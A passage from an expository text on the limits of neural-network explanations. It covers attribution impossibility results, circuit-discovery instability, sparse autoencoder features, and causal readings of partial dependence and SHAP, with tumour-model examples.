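Each of these can change the answer. For example, if covering the edge lowers the raw score by 2.3, a 50% chance of responding drops to 9%, but a 99.9% chance drops only to 99%.

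### What an attribution leaves out

An attribution gives each feature one number, which can't describe the effect of every possible change. For example, the one-input model $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$ outputs −0.25 at $x = 1$.

| Change to $x$ | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| from 1 to 1.2 | +0.13 |
| from 1 to 0.8 | −0.07 |
| from 1 to 0 | +0.25 |

The gradient at $x = 1$ is 0.5, which correctly predicts that a small increase in $x$ raises the output and a small decrease lowers it. But using the gradient to predict the effect of removing $x$ altogether would give the wrong answer, because setting $x$ to 0 raises the output.

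Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ an attribution of −0.25, which correctly describes the difference in output between $x = 1$ and $x = 0$. But lowering $x$ slightly from 1 reduces the output, whereas many people would take a negative attribution to mean that lowering $x$ raises it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a family of functions that includes this one to show that the problem is general. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

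The theorem also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

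Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the sensitivity be the probability that she recognises a falling model, and the specificity the probability that she recognises a rising one, each for the hardest model of its type. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin.

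The proof changes the model away from the input being explained. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Any function that goes from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ therefore gets an attribution of 1, whether it is rising or falling at $x = 1$. With more features, one can still change the function far from the input to give the attribution any desired value.

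This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a random model, drawing the coefficient $a$ in $ax^n - x$ from a bell curve. They state that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between a half and 1. But the risk depends heavily on the baseline. For $n = 2$ and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time, which is within the stated range. A baseline of 0.8 alone also meets their condition, but the sign is then wrong only about 2% of the time.

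For each of eight real datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds and compared attributions for 20 test inputs with the effects of changing the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output depended on it. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, and people usually make claims about regions, so the image result is less worrying than it seems.

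They propose running the model many times with different values of the feature and looking at the outputs. This takes more computing time than a single attribution, but it directly answers the user's question.

A replacement that creates an unnatural input supports a claim about the function the network computes, but not necessarily one about how the network handles the inputs it will receive in use. For example, changing only the darkness of the nuclei affects the two toy tumour models differently, but no slide in their dataset shows that change alone. On those slides, both measurements change together, and the models respond identically.

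### Changing a network from the inside

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work looks for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

Most of the research is on transformers that predict the next word. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a small network that processes each word separately. Every component adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, that later components read. The path from one component to a later one is an edge, and a circuit is usually a set of edges.

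The basic experiment is activation patching. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a coin to". Let $Y$ be the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom" as the next word. A researcher who wants to test one attention head does the following:

1. Run the model on an altered sentence in which Anna gives the coin, and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and record $Y$.
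3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.

With $M(x)$ as the head's output for sentence $x$, the effect is

$$S = Y\big(x, M(x_{\text{altered}})\big) - Y\big(x, M(x)\big).$$

If $Y$ is 3 in the second step and 1 in the third, the effect is −2. Statisticians call this method causal mediation analysis because it measures how much of the effect of changing the sentence passes through one component. If changing the whole sentence takes $Y$ from 3 to −3, the total effect is −6, so a third of it passes through this head.

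The effects of switching off components one at a time don't have to add up to the effect of switching them all off together, and a component can matter even if switching it off alone changes nothing. Suppose an output is the larger of two heads' signals, and both signals are 1. Switching off either head alone leaves the output at 1, but switching off both lowers it to 0. Some transformers contain backup heads that take over in this way when another head is switched off.

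### Different circuits from the same network

Patching one head on one sentence clearly shows how that change affects the network's output on that sentence. A circuit is harder to establish because researchers have to average effects over many sentences and then decide which edges to keep.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the results of this procedure vary. The experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights each. The models had to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, make verbs agree with their subjects, and complete a span of years with a later year.

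In exact calculations on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often about half its mean. This variation isn't measurement error, since an edge may really matter more for some sentences than for others.

Measuring exact effects takes too many runs for larger models, so researchers usually estimate them with edge attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the change in the component's output. This has the same weakness as the input gradient. Applied to $0.75x^2 - x$, it predicts that changing $x$ from 1 to 0 changes the function's value by −0.5, when the true change is +0.25. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

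Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of the sentences for each task and used each resample to search for a circuit. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between two circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap would share about 72% of their edges.

The averages needn't be very noisy. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability probably arises when the procedure turns these averages into a yes-or-no decision about each edge, because edges near the cutoff can easily end up on either side.

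Circuits from newly generated datasets (0.79) and from reworded sentences (0.80) overlapped more than circuits from resampled datasets. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes in wording. But new datasets of the same size should contain at least as much sampling noise as resampled ones, so their higher overlap is surprising and may depend on how the datasets were built.

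Many of the circuits also matched the full model poorly, and differences between poor circuits don't show that good ones are unstable. In the resampling experiment, a circuit running alone disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings on a Llama model, the circuits for the name task had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time.

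The year task gives better evidence. Six of the seven settings produced circuits with an error of about 20%. One of these circuits had ten edges and shared only three of them with another, which had 28. Two circuits can therefore have similar errors but share few edges, even in the same network.

### What happens when analysts choose different settings

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts who searched the same model for a circuit would write compatible statements of how it works.

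Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the name task and set the analysis plan in advance. The plan combined different search methods, ways of replacing a component's output, measures of success, cutoffs and prompts, all taken from published software. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement, such as that the behaviour depends on many components in the early layers.

Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is located in many components in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is located in a few components in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

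Much of this comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do contain information. But an auditor is unlikely to accept a finding that changes more than a quarter of the time.

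Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because setting a head's output to zero and replacing it with the output from another sentence are different interventions and can identify different circuits without either being wrong. The statements don't specify the intervention, so correct answers to different questions look like contradictions. But even among analyses that replaced outputs in the same way, the statements differed 70.1% of the time. Using the same measure of success reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59.4%.

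The differences might matter less if the circuits carried out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits found from different inputs can do this even when they look different. Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits didn't succeed on the same sentences any more often than chance. This reply is weak for the smallest circuits, which were right only about 51% of the time, because circuits that can barely do the task will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the full model uses.

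A circuit can also depend on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from variants of the same task within one model and reported average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. In one case, a circuit found on one variant had a faithfulness score of 39% on a second variant, while the second variant's own circuit scored 93%. A claim about the task in general would have been wrong if it were based on the first variant alone.

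### What the seeds change

Papers on circuits often report results "across seeds", which a reader could mistake for evidence of stability across retraining. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), the seed affects the search for the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) vary the examples used in the search. The language model stays fixed in every row of this table.

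| Study | What varied | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Random resampling of the sentences | 0.56 on average |
| Mahale | Sentences (chosen by the seed) and all other settings | 0.14 on average |
| *Edge Pruning* | Starting values of the search | Usually high, but well below 1 |
| *CircuitSteer* | Contrasting example texts | 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks |
| *Where Animacy Lives* | Seed and the examples used in the search | 0.80 to 1.0 |

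In Mahale's experiment, using the same seed lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so the choice of sentences caused very little of the disagreement.

As with saliency maps, a summary can be more stable than the parts it summarises. *CircuitSteer* uses its circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, although the circuits used to build them overlapped much less.

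### A guarantee for circuits

Researchers can also keep only the parts of a circuit that they still find when the examples change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example with a fixed probability, search for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in almost every search result.

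This gives a mathematical guarantee. If the deletion probability is $p$ and a component must appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the searches, its place in the circuit can't change when someone adds, removes or swaps up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. With their usual image settings, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. The guarantee then covers a change to a single image and holds with 99.9% confidence. They reach an $r$ of 59 with larger datasets, but by this formula each search must then discard nearly 99% of the examples.

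The guarantee applies only to one network and one search method, so it does not cover a retrained network. A stable circuit, like a stable saliency map, can still be unfaithful.

Anani and colleagues switched off the rest of the network to test whether the circuits work on their own. Certified circuits from a ResNet-101 correctly classified 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs using 34% of the components. Ordinary circuits correctly classified 83% using 70% of the components, and the full network correctly classified 78%.

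Each circuit belongs to one class, and Anani and colleagues test it only on images of that class, so this part of the network can easily outscore the whole. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. The full network's answers there were nearly all wrong, so the circuits don't explain them. The language results are easier to interpret, because on the original tasks the certified circuits matched the full model's accuracy of 100% with 38–75% fewer edges than ordinary circuits.

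### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of possible activity and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

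The autoencoder has its own random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only these weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Llama itself stayed the same, so this figure doesn't measure how much retraining changes a language model.

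Much smaller dictionaries are more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times on the same reasoning model. They paired the features between every two runs and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched.

Features that don't match between seeds may still describe the same thing. Two people can describe positions on the same map using different directions, one by how far north and east they are and the other by how far north-east and north-west. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), unstable features often lie in groups of directions that recur between seeds, even though the individual features don't. Removing any one of these features has little effect, and the stable features carry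 most of the information that matters for the model's predictions.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that some features recur because a model's internal activity is built from a fixed set of basic features, and larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in all five larger sizes they tested. Autoencoders trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their features. They varied the size and training data of the autoencoders, but not the training of the models the autoencoders described.

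A causal claim about a feature depends more on what happens when someone changes the feature than on how it was found. Suppose one autoencoder finds a direction that seems to represent refusal. A researcher can remove that direction from the language model's activations and count how often the model still refuses. The result holds for that model even if no other autoencoder finds the same direction. But she can't claim that her autoencoder has found the one set of concepts the model uses, since training with another random seed would produce a different set.

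### Three levels of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The table shows how the ladder applies to a unit inside the tumour network.

| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
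|---|---|---|
| Associational | The unit is more active on slides where the network predicts a response | Recordings of the unit on many slides |
| Interventional | Switching the unit off lowers the score on these slides, on average | Runs with the unit on and off |
| Counterfactual | For this patient's slide, switching the unit off would have changed the prediction | A way to establish what would have happened to this slide |

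Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For example, an earlier layer may drive both a unit and the network's prediction. The unit could then be active whenever the network predicts a response, even though switching it off wouldn't change the prediction.

An average effect doesn't show how a unit affects individual cases either. If switching the unit off raises the score by 0.2 on half of the slides and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the unit affects the score on every slide.

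Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when the claim is about an exactly specified change to a fixed network. The pathologist can turn the unit off, run this patient's slide again, and see whether the prediction changes. If the model samples its output at random, she also has to reuse the same random draws, or she won't know whether a change came from the unit or from chance.

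Their warning applies better to claims about concepts. The claim "The network would have changed its prediction if the tumour had looked less aggressive" doesn't specify which pixels or units to change. Many changes might fit that description and could have different effects. Joshi and colleagues also stress that an intervention can show that a circuit affects a behaviour without showing that it is the only circuit that does, as Méloux and colleagues' results for the year task illustrate.

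### When retraining matters

None of these claims about one network requires stability across retraining. An auditor of Monday's network needs other checks, such as trying different replacement values, more slides and different search settings.

A claim about the training procedure requires testing more networks. The pathologist can cover the same pixels at the tumour's edge for each network and report how the effects vary.

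Internal components are harder to compare because their numbering is arbitrary. The fifth head in one network may function like the second head in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of 26 designs from different initial weights, 50 times for the designs with two to eight layers and five times for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another network whose attention pattern was most similar.

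In one eight-layer design, average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Training deeper models with AdamW, a common optimiser that handles weight decay separately, made their heads more stable and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

Attention scores are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity, as with Grad-CAM maps. Choosing the best match among several heads raises it further. Two heads can also attend to the same words but pass on different information. For these reasons, a similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of a head's function survives retraining. Bali and colleagues compared heads, not complete circuits, so their results show that the parts of a circuit may change, but not whether the circuit as a whole does.

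*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares circuits in a tiny three-layer transformer trained with several thousand seeds. The task requires an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. Three different circuits could do this. After training, the researchers kept one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest error. The best circuit depended on the initial weights, so an experiment could correctly identify the circuit in one network and still be wrong about the next. The researchers restricted the weights to seven adjustable quantities after every training step, so circuits in ordinary models may vary more or less than these did.

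Other small studies found more agreement. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the main results about the parts of induction circuits held across five sets of initial weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four language models trained from different seeds, along with some unexplained differences.

Four or five networks can't support a strong claim about a training procedure, even if they all give the same result. If five out of five networks contain the same circuit, the true share of networks with that circuit could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit rises to about 90%.

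## When can an explanation support a causal claim about the world?

Thirty networks out of thirty can rely on the same feature of a tumour even though changing that feature would do nothing for the patient. Suppose inflammation ($Z$) darkens the cells at the tumour's edge and also makes the drug work better, while the darkness itself ($X$) has no effect on the response ($Y$):

$$X = Z + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = Z + \varepsilon_Y.$$

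Inflammation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 0.25. All the variables are normally distributed.

For a network that sees only $X$, the best possible prediction is a straight line with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8.$$

Every well-trained network learns roughly this slope, whatever its seed, so an input gradient of 0.8 is both faithful and stable across retraining. But darkening the cells with a dye wouldn't change the response. Among patients whose cells happen to have darkness $x$, the average response is $0.8x$. If a doctor set the darkness to $x$, the average response, written $\mathbb E[Y \mid do(X=x)]$, would be 0 for every $x$.

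More data wouldn't reveal the problem. In a second hypothetical world, darkness does cause the response, through $Y = 0.8X$ plus noise with a variance of 0.45. The variances and covariance of $X$ and $Y$ are the same in both worlds, so networks trained on data from either world would have the same accuracy and explanations. Yet raising $X$ by one unit raises the response by 0.8 in the second world and doesn't change it in the first.

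### The back-door criterion and partial dependence

Statisticians can sometimes use a formula to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed that a popular way of plotting a model's behaviour uses the same formula.

The plot shows partial dependence. To compute it for a model $g$, a researcher sets $X$ to the value $x$ for every patient, leaves the other inputs $C$ as they are, and averages the outputs:

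$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x, c_i).$$

The statistical formula, which Judea Pearl published in 1993, is

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X=x)] = \int \mathbb E[Y\mid X=x, C=c]\,dP(c).$$

The two agree if $g$ is close to the true average of $Y$ given $X$ and $C$, and if $C$ satisfies the back-door criterion:

- $X$ doesn't affect any variable in $C$.
- $C$ blocks every back-door path, which is a path between $X$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X$.

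In the tumour example, the only back-door path is $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, and adding $Z$ as an input blocks it. An ideal network then learns $g(x,z) = z$. Its partial dependence on $X$ is the average of $Z$, which is 0 at every $x$, so the plot is a flat line and correctly shows no effect of $X$ on $Y$. Without $Z$ as an input, the partial dependence is $0.8x$.

Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires at least a good predictive model, enough knowledge of the causal structure to justify the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. This causal knowledge is usually the hardest to get. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the criterion.

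Zhao and Hastie tried the approach on 506 areas around Boston to see whether air pollution lowers house prices. They had to assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that those features block every back-door path. In plots from three kinds of model, prices hardly changed as nitrogen oxides increased until the level reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie call their causal assumptions subjective and leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder they couldn't fully adjust for.

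### Why a saliency map isn't enough

A saliency map describes a model near one patient's data, while partial dependence averages over all patients. Suppose darkness ($x$) raises the response in inflamed tumours ($z = 1$) and lowers it in others ($z = -1$), so that the correct model is $g(x,z) = xz$. The gradient for darkness is then 1 for patients with inflamed tumours and −1 for the rest. The partial dependence on darkness is flat because $Z$ averages zero across patients.

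If the back-door criterion holds and the model is right, each gradient estimates the effect of a small change among patients with the same inflammation. But a network can be almost perfectly accurate and still have the wrong gradient, as in the rippled function example. Averaging the gradients over patients makes such errors more likely to cancel.

A map also scores every feature at once, but the criterion has to hold for each feature separately. When a researcher estimates the effect of one feature, all the others serve as $C$, so that feature must not affect any of them. A single map can therefore show the full effect of every feature only if no feature affects another.

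In the Boston housing data, houses farther from the city's employment centres tend to cost more, but when Zhao and Hastie changed only the distance in their model, the predicted price fell as distance grew. They suggest that people will pay to live near the centre, but that conditions there, such as higher crime, push prices down. Crime is a separate input to the model, so changing only the distance leaves out this indirect effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows this kind of direct effect on a model's output, and introduces a separate plot for the total effect.

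A network can rely on features that aren't correlated with the outcome, which Clark and colleagues call suppressors. For example, suppose a network estimates how aggressive a tumour already is ($Y$) from the darkness of its cells on the slide ($D$) and the strength of the laboratory's stain ($S$), where $D = Y + S$ and the stain is unrelated to $Y$. The network can recover $Y$ perfectly by computing $D - S$. Its gradients are then 1 for darkness and −1 for the stain, and with enough training every run will arrive at these gradients. They describe the network exactly, but neither feature is a cause of $Y$, because changing the stain or the darkness on the slide would leave the tumour as it was.

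### Adding the confounder can make the explanation less stable

Giving the network $Z$ as well as $X$ removes the confounding, but $X$ and $Z$ have a correlation of about 0.89, so accurate models can again split the weight between them differently. The correct weight on $X$ is 0, but a linear model can give it any weight between −0.22 and 0.22 and still have a mean squared error that exceeds the minimum by at most 1% of the variance of $Y$.

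Suppose the initial weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training takes 100 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1 on half the average squared error. Across runs, the final weight on $X$ has mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.20, and it is negative in nearly a quarter of the networks. The networks' average squared error exceeds the minimum by only about 1.4% of the variance of $Y$.

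The networks trained without the confounder as an input all gave 0.8, although the correct answer is 0. The results varied among networks trained with it, but most were much closer to 0. A researcher who chose the inputs that gave the most stable explanation would therefore leave out the confounder and get the wrong answer.

Zhao and Hastie found a similar disagreement when they used partial dependence to estimate how a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, with data on 398 car models. The effect looked small in all three kinds of predictive model, but its trend differed between them. The models differed in kind as well as in seed, so training randomness isn't the only possible reason.

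### What a confidence interval should include

Suppose a researcher trains one of these networks on both $X$ and $Z$, and it gives $X$ a weight of 0.35. If she calculates a confidence interval from how much the slope varies between patients, its width will be zero, because a linear model has the same slope for everyone. But another seed could easily have given $X$ a weight of −0.05. To support a claim about the world, her interval would also have to account for the other networks she could have trained.

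It has to allow for other patients too, since a different sample would also have produced a different network. The most direct approach is to train $m$ networks, each with a new seed and a new sample of patients, and compute the partial dependence of each. The interval at $x$ is then

$$\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(x) \pm t\,\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(x)$ is the average over the networks, $s(x)$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is about 2 for a 95% interval if $m$ is at least 30. A researcher with only one dataset can train on random parts of it instead. These parts share many patients, though, so the networks vary less than they would with new samples and the interval tends to be too narrow.

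Even the ideal version can get the true effect wrong, because it estimates what the average network does. In the example, the average weight on $X$ is 0.15 and the true effect is 0. An interval from 50 networks would run from about 0.10 to 0.21, and training more networks would only narrow it around the wrong value. The error comes from stopping training too early. With a deep network and real data, a researcher usually can't tell how large such an error is.

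The interval leaves out missing confounders as well. Without $Z$, it would be a narrow band around 0.8.

An explanation applies only to the circumstances that produced the data. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because existing policy sent these patients straight to intensive care. Even if the apparent benefit of asthma had a narrow uncertainty interval, a hospital that sent these patients home because of it would endanger them.

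### Changing an input and changing the world

The same confusion arises with SHAP, which has to fill in values for the features it treats as absent. The marginal version draws these values from all patients, while the conditional version draws them only from patients who match on the features still present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

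Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal version is the correct definition. In their example, two features always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal version gives all 0.5 to the first feature. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, because knowing the second feature reveals the first, even though the model ignores the second.

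The table applies both versions to the tumour example, for a patient with $X = 1$ and $Z = 1$.

| Model | Marginal credit for $X$ | Conditional credit for $X$ | Effect on the response of raising $X$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only $X$ and outputs $0.8X$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sees both and outputs $Z$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The marginal version correctly describes both models. But in the first row, neither it nor any other way of filling in values would correctly describe the disease, because the model itself is misleading about the disease.

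This limit follows from a distinction that Janzing and colleagues make between the true features of an object and the numbers entered into the algorithm. Changing one of these numbers breaks its link to the true feature and leaves the distribution of the other inputs as it was. The marginal version computes the effect of such a change. This calculation assumes only that the inputs determine the output. It doesn't use any information about what causes what in the patient, so it can't show which features of the patient affect others.

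Repainting the tumour's edge in a slide image can show whether the edge affects the network's score, but not whether it affects the response. Learning that requires changing the tissue itself, perhaps in an animal or a cell culture.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, add that the marginal version corresponds to an intervention on the real features only if none of them causes another. The same restriction limits what a saliency map can show.

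### Comparing a network's behaviour across hospitals

Data from several hospitals may help to separate causes from shortcuts, because shortcuts often differ between hospitals. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to test the features of an already trained network.

They choose one hospital as a reference. At every other hospital $e$, they replace each patient's value of feature $j$ with random values from the reference hospital, and record the average size of the change in the network's output, $R_j(e)$. The normalised sensitivity ratio is

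$$\mathrm{NSR}_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[R_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_e[R_j(e)]\big)^2}.$$

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that in a linear setting the ratio is zero for causes and positive for spurious features. The proof assumes that the causes have the same distribution at every hospital and that the spurious features all shift together. It also requires at least two hospitals besides the reference hospital, and their shifts from the reference must differ in size.

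For example, suppose the scanners at two other hospitals shift a spurious measurement by one and two standard deviations. The average changes in output are 1.40 and 2.10 times the feature's weight, and the ratio is about 0.04. If one scanner instead shifts the measurement up by one standard deviation and the other down by one, both changes are 1.40 times the weight, so the ratio is zero and the spurious measurement is wrongly identified as a cause.

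In a linear network, the feature's weight cancels out of the ratio. The ratio then depends only on how the feature's distribution varies between hospitals, so a researcher could calculate it without the network. It stays the same across retraining only because it contains almost no information about what the network learned.

In the tumour example, the ratio can be wrong in both directions. If all the hospitals have similar patients and scanners, the ratio for $X$ is zero and darkness looks like a cause. If some hospitals treat more inflamed tumours than others, the ratio for $Z$ is positive and the true cause looks spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and recommend checking whether the supposed causes have stable averages.

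On simulated data that met the assumptions, with at least five hospitals and large enough shifts, the ratio separated causes from spurious features perfectly in all 30 repetitions. Results on real data were much weaker. In records of bicycle rentals, Vlontzos and colleagues used domain knowledge to label eight of 12 features as causes. About 75% of the seven features that their best versions ranked as most causal were among these eight, compared with an average of 67% for a random choice. On a wine dataset, the figure was 50–57%, compared with about 55% by chance.

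The bicycle data also violated the method's main assumption, because the average temperature, one of the eight supposed causes, shifted by 6–9 °C between the periods used in place of hospitals.

### Learning causal effects from simulated worlds

Flaxman and colleagues don't explain a trained network at all. Their method, FADO, takes a table of data and estimates what would happen to the outcome if someone raised each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above:

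$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_i=+1)] - \mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\text{standard deviation of } Y}.$$

FADO is a transformer trained on simulated data. Flaxman and colleagues drew random causal models from 11 families, generated a table of data from each and calculated the true effects. FADO learned to predict those effects from the table alone. Given a new table, it approximates the average effect over all the simulated causal models that could have produced it, giving more weight to those that are common in the simulations.

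This average can be wrong in all of those worlds. In the two worlds at the start of this section, the effects of $X$ are 0 and 1.6 on FADO's scale. If the simulations contained only these two worlds, in equal numbers, the best answer from a table of $X$ and $Y$ would be their average, 0.8.

The next table shows how closely three methods' scores correlated with the true effects in simulated datasets with five features. Each row covers 500 causal models.

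| Simulated data | FADO | SHAP | Plain correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise not a bell curve | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear, noise a bell curve | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

FADO did best when the noise didn't follow a bell curve, because such noise makes it possible to tell a cause from its effect in the data. It also handled an observed confounder well. In 50 simulated versions of the structure $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ does not affect $Y$ and the data included $Z$, it gave $X$ an average effect of 0.01.

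These tests favour FADO because the test data came from the same families as its training data. Its intervals are also far too narrow when the data fit several causal structures. With Gaussian noise, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true effects contained only about 25% of the nonzero ones.

FADO's training is also random. Three models with the same setup but different training seeds produced estimates that had correlations of 0.945, 0.951 and 0.960 with the true effects. Their estimates for a particular table could still differ.

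### Checking the answers by experiment

Randomised trials provide a harder test because they measure an effect directly. Flaxman and colleagues ran FADO on data from 124 trials, and its estimates of the treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. But randomisation removes confounding, so comparing the treated and untreated groups already gives the right answer. The test therefore shows little about how well FADO would work without randomisation.

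Flaxman and colleagues got a more revealing result with data from a marketing experiment, in which a company had randomly sent some customers an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. They added several misleading columns to the data, including one that was the outcome plus noise. Changing that column couldn't make anyone visit the website. SHAP ranked it first, which was correct as a description of the model, since the model relied on it heavily. FADO also gave it the largest effect, 1.03, and gave the e-mail an effect of −0.01, although the experiment had found an effect of 0.22.

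The other check used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose lights researchers can set one by one. The task was to explain one sensor's reading from the light settings and other sensors' readings. As in the tumour example, there is a common cause, because the sensors respond to the same lights. One of the other sensors had a correlation of 0.90 with the reading to be explained, although the sensors in this device cannot affect each other's readings.

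SHAP's two highest-scoring features were the blue and green lights, and experiments confirmed that these had the largest effects. The sensor came third, just ahead of the red light, which does affect the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues write that SHAP ranked the sensor first, but their own figures put it third. FADO ranked the sensor above all the lights, with an estimated effect of 0.92, though the sensors were doubtful according to its uncertainty estimates.

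Flaxman and colleagues also made a back-door adjustment using the device's published causal graph. It reduced the sensor's estimated effect to 0.03 and put the blue light's at 1.58, close to the measured 1.70. However, it gave an estimated effect of −0.30 for another feature that has none.
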